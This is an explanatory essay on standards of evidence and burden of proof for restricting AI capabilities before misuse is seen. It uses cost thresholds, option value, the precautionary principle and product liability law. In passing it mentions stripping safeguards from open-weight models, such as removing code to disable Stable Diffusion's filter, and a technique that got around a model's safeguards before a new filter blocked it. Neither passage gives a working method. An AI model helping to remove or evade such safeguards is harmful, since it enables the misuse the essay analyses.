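# Standards of evidence for acting against AI misuse that has not yet been observed

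## What it means to act before misuse is observed

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) excludes accidents and incompetent use because they lack that intent. Developers and governments try to prevent misuse with restrictions, which limit who can use a capability, what they can use it for, or whether the developer releases it at all. Many restrictions respond to harm that has already happened. Others come earlier, when a developer has found that a model can do something dangerous and someone must decide whether to restrict that capability even though no misuse is known.

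In one such case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed in December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not report that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. They still restricted access to the findings, kept their methods unpublished and began adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. The US government had taken a similar approach three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that one of them, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately.

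Nobody waited for an attack before making these decisions. But the people applying the restrictions also thought that some restrictions would go too far. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who holds that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### The evidence dilemma

This difficulty is usually called the evidence dilemma. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that over 100 experts helped produce. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If governments act early, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful and may find them hard to remove later, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

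Bengio and colleagues write that harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust empirical evidence behind them. For other risks, particularly those that may come with future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Anyone judging misuse that has not yet been observed has to rely mostly on this second kind of evidence, because there are no cases to count. In 2025, for example, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

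More research would ease the dilemma but not remove it. Developers know which safety problems came up while they were building a model and how it performed on internal tests, but much of this information stays inside the company, and waiting does not by itself lead them to disclose it.

The word "acting" also makes the dilemma unclear. It can mean asking a company for a report or outlawing its product, and it would be odd if both needed the same evidence.

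### Four questions that debates run together

Environmental and health regulators have had a similar argument for decades over the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it. *Precautionary Principles*, a survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that versions of the principle differ in whether they address standards of evidence, the plausibility of a threat, the burden of proof, or the choice of measure. Each of these four topics raises a question about AI misuse.

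1. What kind of evidence counts? It might be reported cases only, or also laboratory studies, expert judgement and analogies with other technologies.
2. How strong must the evidence be before someone may take a given measure? This is the evidentiary bar.
3. Who carries the burden of proof? In other words, which side loses if the evidence settles nothing?
4. What measure is at stake?

Two well-known statements of the precautionary principle show that a position on how strong the evidence must be doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This addresses the strength of the evidence and, through the word "cost-effective", the measure, but it doesn't assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement of 1998, which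 some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up, puts that burden on whoever proposes the activity, so a person can accept Rio and reject Wingspread without contradiction.

The kind of evidence is easy to confuse with its strength. The philosopher Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that a threat be serious and plausible. Coherence, analogy and precedent count towards plausibility, so a threat can meet this standard and still be very improbable.

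Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean the duty to raise an issue, to produce evidence on it, or to persuade the judge or jury. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that the resources and expertise needed to produce useful evidence about AI are increasingly concentrated in AI companies. An outside body that has to prove danger may therefore be unable to obtain the evidence it needs.

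There are two ways to assign the burden of proof for a single restriction. A rule-in standard applies the restriction only once someone has shown danger, while a rule-out standard applies it unless someone has shown that the danger is absent. Anthropic followed a rule-out standard in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections that it calls ASL-3. It had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections, but *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. In its fuller report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need". The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* argues for something like this as a general norm. It objects to presuming a model safe whenever evaluators fail to find danger, and argues that developers should supply evidence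 of safety.

The assignment matters because tests often don't settle whether a model is dangerous. According to *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous in practice. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find failure less reassuring, because current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely show, with statistical rigour, that it cannot. The same results may therefore leave a dangerous model unrestricted under a rule-in standard, or hold back a harmless one under a rule-out standard.

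Suppose that a health official and a trade official have to decide whether to limit a biology model to vetted laboratories. They agree that a controlled experiment is the right kind of evidence, that a question is settled only at 95% confidence, and that they should consider no measure harsher than vetted access. In the experiment, novices with the model do somewhat better at laboratory tasks than novices without it. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be a sign of a large effect. The trade official concludes that the model should go to everyone because nobody has shown danger, while the health official concludes that vetting should start because nobody has shown the danger to be absent. Both have read the experiment correctly, but they disagree about which side bears the burden of proof, and reanalyzing the statistics would not reveal that disagreement.

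### Restrictions from mild to severe

Almost any attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Measures differ in how much they hinder good uses and for how long.

| Measure | What it costs | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: the developer tells a regulator or the public what a model can do and what has gone wrong | Staff time and some commercial secrecy | Yes, except that nobody can take back what the developer has disclosed |
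| Monitoring: the developer watches how people use the model | Users' privacy and the expense of watching | Yes, at any time |
| Output filters: software blocks certain answers | Some harmless requests fail | Yes, the developer can loosen them |
| Vetted access: only users who pass a check get the capability | Paperwork, and the exclusion of honest users who cannot pass | Yes, by admitting more users |
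| Delayed release | Everyone waits for the benefits, including people who defend against attacks | It ends by itself, but the lost time is gone |
| Withheld weights: users can reach the model only through the developer's service | Outsiders cannot fully study the model, adapt it freely or run it on their own machines | Yes, the developer can publish later |
| A ban on developing or releasing the model | All the benefits of the model | Yes in law, often slowly |

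Reporting and monitoring barely restrict anyone. They still count as acting before misuse is observed, because a decision maker can start with them and because they help to produce the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events as ways of generating evidence. The wider dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy includes the question of whether mild measures therefore need less evidence at the outset.

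Filters and vetted access often go together. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it conceded that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, so it is only a rough upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by mistakes. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2 through expanded verification programmes.

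Governments can reverse severe measures too. In the summer of 2026, a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. On 1 July, about three weeks after the launch, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models had returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A statutory ban would probably take much longer to lift. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and there is little reason to expect repeal to be quick.

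### Why nobody can recall released weights

Every measure in the table is at least partly reversible, but failing to restrict a model's weights becomes irreversible once they are published.

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. A large model has billions of weights or more. They hold what the model has learned in training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the files that contain the weights can copy them.

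With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and people send in their requests. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a user, or fix a fault for everybody at once. With an open-weight model, people download the files and run them where the developer can't see what they do. They can retrain the model on harmful examples or strip out its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that removing a few lines of code was enough to disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A website that hosts the files can take them down, which will stop many casual users but won't remove the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

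Publishing a model's weights has considerable benefits, especially for people without much money. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, studying their flaws, and keeping sensitive data on one's own devices. When a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk. But a developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot withdraw them later, even if severe harms start to emerge, as Anderljung and Hazell note in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*.

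### What "not yet observed" can mean

Misuse of a capability counts as not yet observed when there is no public record of anyone using that capability, in an AI system of that strength, to cause harm. Four different situations fit this description.

A type of misuse may not have been observed because nobody has tried it. In 2021 two researchers reversed the usual penalty on toxicity in MegaSyn, an AI program for drug discovery. Within a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents such as the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell discuss this as a reason for restrictions, although no attacker was involved. The case is evidence of what a program can do, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone wants to use one that way.

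Someone may also have attempted misuse without anyone noticing. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 responses to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the responses seriously until the student told them what had happened. If the student had kept quiet, there might be no record of the episode. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to detect because people can run them where nobody is monitoring their use.

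A developer may also detect misuse and not publish it. Outsiders can't distinguish this from an absence of misuse. A duty to report would reveal it, but wouldn't help with misuse the developer had missed. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current safeguards reduce risk.

Finally, people may have already done the same harm with weaker tools. Forgers could alter photographs in Photoshop long before image generators existed, though realistic fakes took time and usually reached few people. Fraudsters wrote "spear phishing" messages by hand, tailoring each one to trick a particular person. Researchers then built SNAP_R, a simple AI system that sent phishing tweets much faster than a human operator could, with a similar click-through rate in a small experiment. In such cases, some people clearly want to cause the harm, but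 the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new AI system adds beyond existing tools, is still uncertain.

A single case can fall into more than one of these situations. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that uses the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. But the National Security Agency warned, in the announcement that Matishak and Martin covered, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. They might use AI to do the decrypting, and the victims might never learn of it.

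## How probable a harm must be before a restriction is worth its cost

If nobody is known to have misused an AI capability, people deciding whether to restrict it have no cases to count. They can still estimate the probability of serious misuse, but the estimate is of little use until they know how high the probability must be to justify the restriction. That depends on what people would lose under the restriction and how much harm it would prevent.

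### The threshold

Let p be the probability that people will use the capability to cause a particular harm within a year, and let L be the size of the loss in dollars. A restriction costs C per year and prevents a share r of the harm. Without the restriction, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − r)pL, but society also pays C. Restricting is therefore worthwhile when C is less than prL, or

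p > C / (rL).

Suppose a restriction costs $50 million a year and would halve the expected damage from an attack. If the attack would do $20 billion of damage, the restriction is worth its cost once the yearly probability of an attack exceeds 0.5%. If the attack would do $200 million of damage, the probability has to exceed 50%. The threshold is a hundred times higher because the loss is a hundred times smaller. A rule that harm must be "likely" before anyone restricts a capability would suit the smaller attack, but it would rule out restrictions against the larger one that are well worth their cost.

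The formula assumes that at most one such harm happens in a year. C covers everything people lose through the restriction, including the good uses it blocks, and is assumed to be the same whether or not the capability turns out to be dangerous. The share r allows for attackers who switch to another tool. If an equally capable model is free to download, restricting this one might prevent only 5% of the harm, which would raise the threshold in the $20 billion case from 0.5% to 5%. The formula also counts a single $20 billion disaster the same as a hundred losses of $200 million. Giving disasters double weight would halve the threshold.

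### The same arithmetic in court

American lawyers know a version of this rule from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker and sank. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether her owner had been careless. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable if B was less than P multiplied by L. This is the threshold above with B in place of C and r equal to 1, as if the precaution prevented the whole harm.

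The precaution in the case would have prevented only part of the harm. Hand found that an attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men who checked its lines would have ignored him. But the attendant could have called for help after the collision, and two nearby tugs had pumps that would have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore separated the "collision damages" from the "sinking damages" and reduced only what the owner could recover for the sinking. He put no figures into his formula, but reasoned from conditions in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs moved barges constantly and an owner could reasonably expect that somebody might do the work carelessly.

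Courtroom standards of proof fit the same pattern. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) traces the idea to Kaplan, who proposed in 1967 that the standard should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the notation of an MIT OpenCourseWare course, a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting the innocent is ten times worse, the standard is 91%. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, roughly the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case.

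AI policy can err by restricting needlessly, which wastes C, or by failing to restrict when the harm is coming, which costs rL, the harm the restriction would have prevented, minus the C saved. Putting these costs into Kaplan's formula gives the same threshold as before, C/(rL). In the $20 billion case, failing to restrict is 199 times as costly as restricting needlessly, so a probability of 0.5% is enough to justify the restriction. In the $200 million case, each mistake costs $50 million, so the threshold is 50%, as in a civil court.

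Critics of Kaplan object that correct decisions have costs and benefits too. Jellema reports that the ten-to-one ratio can support a criminal standard anywhere from 55% to 95%, depending on how one values those costs and benefits. The formula for restrictions already accounts for this by including the cost C even when a restriction is justified. Counting C only for unjustified restrictions would lower the threshold in the $200 million case from 50% to 33%.

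Courts also make decisions about future harms. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that standards of proof "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. The Court required "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital involuntarily and indefinitely, because it gave great weight to the person's liberty. A filter that refuses some chemistry questions restricts people much less than confinement does, so there is little reason to require such a high standard of proof for it.

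### What it is worth to wait

The analysis so far has treated each year separately. But people may learn more about a capability over time, and some decisions cannot be reversed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines this problem for the natural environment, where developing a wilderness cannot be undone. The economist Claude Henry published related work in the same year. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, calls the result quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

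Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new capability is dangerous, meaning that each year it brings a 25% chance of a misuse that does $20 billion of damage. Otherwise it poses no risk. A one-year study will determine whether it is dangerous. As before, a restriction costs $50 million a year and prevents half the harm. The developer can restrict the model while the study runs, or publish its weights now, which can't be undone.

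During the study year, the probability of harm is 2% of 25%, or 0.5%, which equals the threshold. The restriction costs $50 million and prevents an expected $50 million of harm, so the developer has no reason to prefer either choice on that year's figures alone.

Counting the nine years after the study changes the answer. If the capability proves dangerous and the developer still controls the model, restricting it will prevent an expected $2.5 billion of harm each year at a cost of $50 million, for a net gain of $2.45 billion a year, or $22.05 billion over nine years. A developer who publishes the weights loses the ability to impose this restriction later. There is only a 2% chance of needing that ability, so today it is worth 2% of the $22.05 billion, or about $441 million.

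With the same figures, irreversibility lowers the threshold about tenfold. If the developer could reverse the release, a year's restriction would be worthwhile only if the capability had more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the release could not be reversed, a chance of about 0.2% would be enough.

The $441 million depends on some generous assumptions:

- The study costs nothing extra and always gives the right answer.
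- The harm can recur, with the same 25% chance every year. If it can happen only once, and the developer lifts the restriction afterwards, the figure falls to about $136 million.
- A dollar in ten years counts as much as a dollar now. Discounting at 5% a year reduces the figure to about $348 million.
- Nobody else publishes an equally capable model. If a rival does so at the end of the third year, only two years of control are at stake, worth $98 million.
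- The developer restricts the model if the study finds danger and lifts the restriction if it doesn't.

The last assumption, that the restriction can be lifted, matters as much as the science. If nobody could lift it, the study's findings would also be wasted. The study has a 98% chance of clearing the capability, and society would then pay $50 million a year for nine years for no benefit. The expected waste is again $441 million. Irreversibility is therefore an argument for a temporary restriction, and in this example it counts as heavily against a permanent ban as against publishing the weights.

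If nobody learned anything from the study, the chance of danger would stay at 2%, the expected benefits of restricting would only equal the expected losses every year, and keeping control would have no value. A developer who withholds a model "until we know more" but funds no research therefore cannot use this argument.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if one preserves the choice, from the Dixit-Pindyck option value, which is the net value of preserving it. In the example, both are $441 million because the study year breaks even. If restricting cost $150 million that year instead, the value of learning would still be $441 million, but the net value of waiting would fall to $341 million. Waiting would no longer be worthwhile if restricting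 cost more than $491 million that year.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Many laws and treaties on health and the environment approach the same problem through the precautionary principle. Its weak form, found in Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is consistent with the threshold, because preventing a harm with a 1% chance may be well worth the cost, and Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions a truism, though a useful one against interest groups that demand unambiguous evidence of harm.

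The strong form of the precautionary principle, as Sunstein defines it, calls for regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. It requires very little scientific plausibility. He borrows from the legal scholar Richard Stewart a "prohibitory" version, which bans an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. This version applies a rule-out standard to the most severe measure available and leaves the restriction's cost, C, out of the comparison.

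The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between these two. Before anyone invokes the principle, somebody must have identified potentially dangerous effects, and a scientific evaluation must have left the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measures should then meet six conditions:

- They are proportional to the chosen level of protection.
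- They do not discriminate between comparable situations.
- They are consistent with measures already taken in similar cases.
- They rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- They are subject to review as new scientific data arrive.
- They can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The Commission wrote these conditions for the environment and for human, animal and plant health, so they apply to AI misuse only by analogy. But they fit the example of the one-year study well. The cost-benefit examination brings C back into the decision. The duty to produce evidence makes it more likely that somebody will run the study, and review gives officials a chance to lift the restriction if the capability turns out to be safe. The Commission adds that provisional measures should last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk too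 high for society to accept, a period that may not end on a date set in advance.

The EU's precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof only in some cases. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so their makers must supply evidence of safety. For most other products, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official EU summary, says that consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, although authorities may shift the burden to the producer in a particular case. The Commission also accepts that a total ban is sometimes disproportionate and sometimes the only possible response.

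Sunstein finds most of this sensible, but he questions the Commission's view that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. He points out that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage people's health.

### Why the strong form gives no answer

Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that it "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions create risks too. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. If the developer releases it, criminals may use it to break into hospitals' systems. If the developer withholds it, hospitals may leave flaws unfixed that the model would have found, and criminals may discover them by other means. Either choice could lead to serious harm and nobody can show that either is safe, so the strong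 form forbids both.

Supporters of the strong form of the precautionary principle could reply that it is meant to regulate new activities, not the decision to hold back. But a patient whose hospital has lost its records is harmed just as much when the cause is inaction. Sunstein attributes the appeal of the strong form partly to loss aversion, which means that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. People tend to see harm from a released model as a loss and unfixed flaws as only a missed gain. Sunstein also mentions the tendency to worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A vivid story about an AI-assisted attack might well get more attention than a thousand unfixed flaws.

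Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) still supports precaution, but under two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should spend resources to preserve the option of preventing it later, much as the developer does by keeping the weights during the study. When catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

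One possible rule for deciding how far those precautions should go is maximin, which means choosing the course whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's later essay *We simply do not know* considers this rule for Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The essay builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, who hold that maximin is reasonable when probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about what the cautious course gives up.

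Maximin can favour a restriction that costs far more than it is worth. Suppose the restriction against the $20 billion attack halved the damage but cost $5 billion a year. The worst outcome would be a loss of $15 billion with the restriction and $20 billion without it, so maximin favours restricting. Under the threshold formula, however, the restriction is worthwhile only if the attack is more than 50% likely. A regulator who knew nothing about the probability might still prefer maximin, but one who knew it was below 5% would be spending at least ten times what the restriction was worth. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one worst case is far worse than the other and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up a great deal.

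### Whether the probabilities mean anything

This arithmetic needs a value for p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no such value is available for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the physics that connects them, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves only personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

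Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, an estimate near the top of the experts' range was at least a hundred times one near the bottom of the forecasters' range.

A forecaster's track record cannot settle whom to believe about rare harms. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster exaggerates every risk below 1%, sometimes enormously. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

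This objection is serious, but it applies more to some kinds of misuse than to others. Criminals commit fraud and break into computers every day, so analysts can start from past cases and estimate how much a new model would add. The chance that someone will use AI to start a pandemic is much harder to estimate, because there are few past attempts and a determined attacker, unlike an asteroid, adapts to precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection mostly holds for harms of that kind.

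As is often pointed out, any decision about a restriction implies a probability. A regulator who declines to pay $50 million a year to halve the chance of a $20 billion loss acts as if the yearly chance were below 0.5%. But this implied probability isn't evidence about the risk. *We simply do not know* notes that one can infer such probabilities even from the choices of the author's two Labradors, so inferring them doesn't show that the chooser is well informed. To defend either choice, the regulator needs reasons to think the chance is above or below 0.5%, but doesn't need an exact probability.

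A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the risk estimates are unreliable, they also cannot support the essay's confident statement that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on the government, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, especially when the restrictions would hurt some people more than others, such as those who rely on open models. Better forecasting would not settle who bears that burden. The argument applies mainly to governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

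*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies define maximum probabilities of harm, as some other industries do. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The paper advises AI companies not to let such limits decide matters automatically, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. It proposes using the limits mainly to help choose which model abilities should trigger safeguards, since developers can test abilities more easily than they can measure risk.

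### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Another worry is that the formula could justify almost any restriction. If L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, a $50 million restriction that prevents half the harm is worthwhile at a yearly probability of one in a million. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite.

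Someone who imagines a one-in-a-million catastrophe must also show that the restriction would prevent a good share of that risk without causing an equally unlikely catastrophe. Blocking biology questions might stop a terrorist, but it might also stop the one researcher who would have found a treatment for the next pandemic. When both chances are guesses of about one in a million, nobody can tell whether r is positive, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to impose the restriction.

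Money is also limited. *We simply do not know* describes a hypothetical society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, along with less terrible ones that are up to 90% likely. If the society spends heavily to eliminate even one of the potentially catastrophic hazards, it may have nothing left for the less terrible ones. The cost of a restriction therefore includes the protection that the same money and attention could have provided elsewhere.

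Most writers also set a minimum of plausibility. Gardiner would consider only "credible threats", and the Commission requires a scientific evaluation, although it would take account of a minority view among reputable scientists. Such a minimum excludes mere stories, but it doesn't follow from the formula, so people have to choose it and will disagree about where to set it. For misuse, a reasonable minimum might be a described route from the capability to the harm, with evidence for each step. Meeting it would support only a judgement that the route is plausible, and a plausible route may still be very unlikely.

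### The good uses that a restriction blocks

The cost of a restriction is easy to underestimate because companies can look up what they pay for filters and staff, but not what is lost when a medicine arrives late. If a restriction on a biology model delayed research worth $1 billion a year, the threshold in the $20 billion case would be 10.5% instead of 0.5%. According to *We simply do not know*, regulators should consider the best case as well as the worst, since new technologies may promise "miracles". These benefits are often as speculative as the harms, so anyone who demands hard evidence of the harms should also demand it of the benefits.

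Losing defensive uses affects r as well as C. Suppose that restricting the software model would prevent 60% of the harm from attackers, but that defenders who lose the model would leave more flaws open, adding back harm equal to 10% of the original amount. The net share prevented is then 50%, as in the first example. If the lost defence adds back 50% instead, r falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 2.5%. If it adds back more than 60%, the restriction increases the total harm, and no probability of attack could justify it.

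The design of the restriction determines whether defenders lose the model. Vetted access, like the access a small group of cyberdefenders had to Claude Mythos 5, can keep r high if the people who receive the model protect most of what is at risk. A small group probably can't replace all the independent programmers who would have fixed flaws in their own software.

### When the probability is only a range

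An honest estimate of p will usually be a range, possibly a wide one. *We simply do not know* recommends breakeven analysis for such cases. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead, even if nobody can say which benefit is most likely. To apply the same method to a threshold, one only has to check whether the whole range for p lies on one side of it.

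Suppose experts place the yearly probability of the harm between 0.1% and 5% and cannot narrow that range. Each restriction in the table below prevents half the harm. In the last row, as in the earlier example, it is uncertain whether the capability is dangerous, and a one-year study would resolve that uncertainty.

| Choice | Threshold for p | Result if p is between 0.1% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $5 million a year against a $20 billion harm | 0.05% | Restrict |
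| Pay $50 million a year against a $20 billion harm | 0.5% | Unsettled |
| Pay $1 billion a year against a $20 billion harm | 10% | Do not restrict |
| Pay $50 million a year against a $200 million harm | 50% | Do not restrict |
| Pay $50 million for one year of study instead of irrevocably releasing a capability that could do $20 billion of harm | About 0.05% | Restrict during the study |

Four of the five choices stay the same even if estimates of the probability differ fifty-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates, but they would also require each policy to be helpful on balance if the risk is negligible. The restrictions in the first and last rows fail that stricter test because, if p were practically zero, their cost of $5 million or $50 million would buy only reassurance.

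When the evidence doesn't settle whether a harm is probable enough to justify restricting a capability, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. The capability stays unrestricted under a rule-in standard, which requires evidence that the harm is probable enough, but is restricted under a rule-out standard, which requires evidence that it is not. Jellema notes that some legal systems require a certain level of confidence in the estimated probability of a future crime, as well as a certain probability. Applied to AI misuse, that confidence requirement would work as a rule-in standard.

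If p is really 0.1%, the restriction costs $50 million and prevents an expected $10 million of harm, a net loss of $40 million. If p is really 5%, leaving the capability unrestricted saves $50 million but allows an expected $500 million of harm that the restriction would have prevented, a net loss of $450 million. Failing to restrict is the worse mistake by a factor of about eleven, which gives some reason to prefer the rule-out standard in this case. If new evidence brought the top of the range below 0.9% while the bottom stayed at 0.1%, the needless restriction would become the larger mistake.

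## Foreseeable misuse in product liability

Courts have been judging misuse for much longer than AI developers have, usually without putting a number on its probability. Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. A manufacturer can be liable even if someone misused the product, as long as the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable maker would have expected it. The misuse need not have happened before. The EU's AI Act has a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". American courts don't treat foreseeability as enough by itself, and they usually consider it only after somebody has been hurt, so it offers limited support for restricting an AI capability early.

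### How a US court deals with a misused product

Suppose a company sells a nail gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger. A thief takes one from a building site and shoots a passer-by, who sues the company. The rules vary by state, but the passer-by generally faces several obstacles to winning the case.

To be liable for negligence, a company must have owed the injured person a duty of care. Judges, not juries, decide whether it did. In New York they weigh what people reasonably expect, how many claims would follow, who is best placed to prevent the harm, and public policy. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), a suit against gun makers, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, wrote that "[f]oreseeability, alone, does not define duty". Foreseeability only determines how far a duty extends once the court has found one. A company generally has no duty to control other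 people, even if it could, unless its relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim puts it in the best position to prevent the harm.

The nail gun must also have been defective. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 2 recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under the official comments, sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse. Misuse may be relevant to whether there was a defect, what caused the injury, or how to divide responsibility.

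The passer-by therefore needs to propose a better design, such as a nail gun that fires only while its tip is pressed against a surface. The court compares the harm the new design would prevent with its cost and any loss of usefulness, much as the Hand formula does for precautions in general. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

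The plaintiff must also prove causation. If the thief was close enough to press the tip against the victim, the safer nail gun would have fired too, and the claim would probably fail.

Finally, the company can argue that the thief's crime was a superseding cause, meaning one that relieves the company of liability even if its design contributed to the injury. Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a deliberate crime is normally a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity. The exception is when the defendant realised, or should have realised, that it might be creating such an opportunity and that someone might take it. Section 449 adds that a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime was what made the conduct careless, as when a company sells a faulty lock and a burglar gets in.

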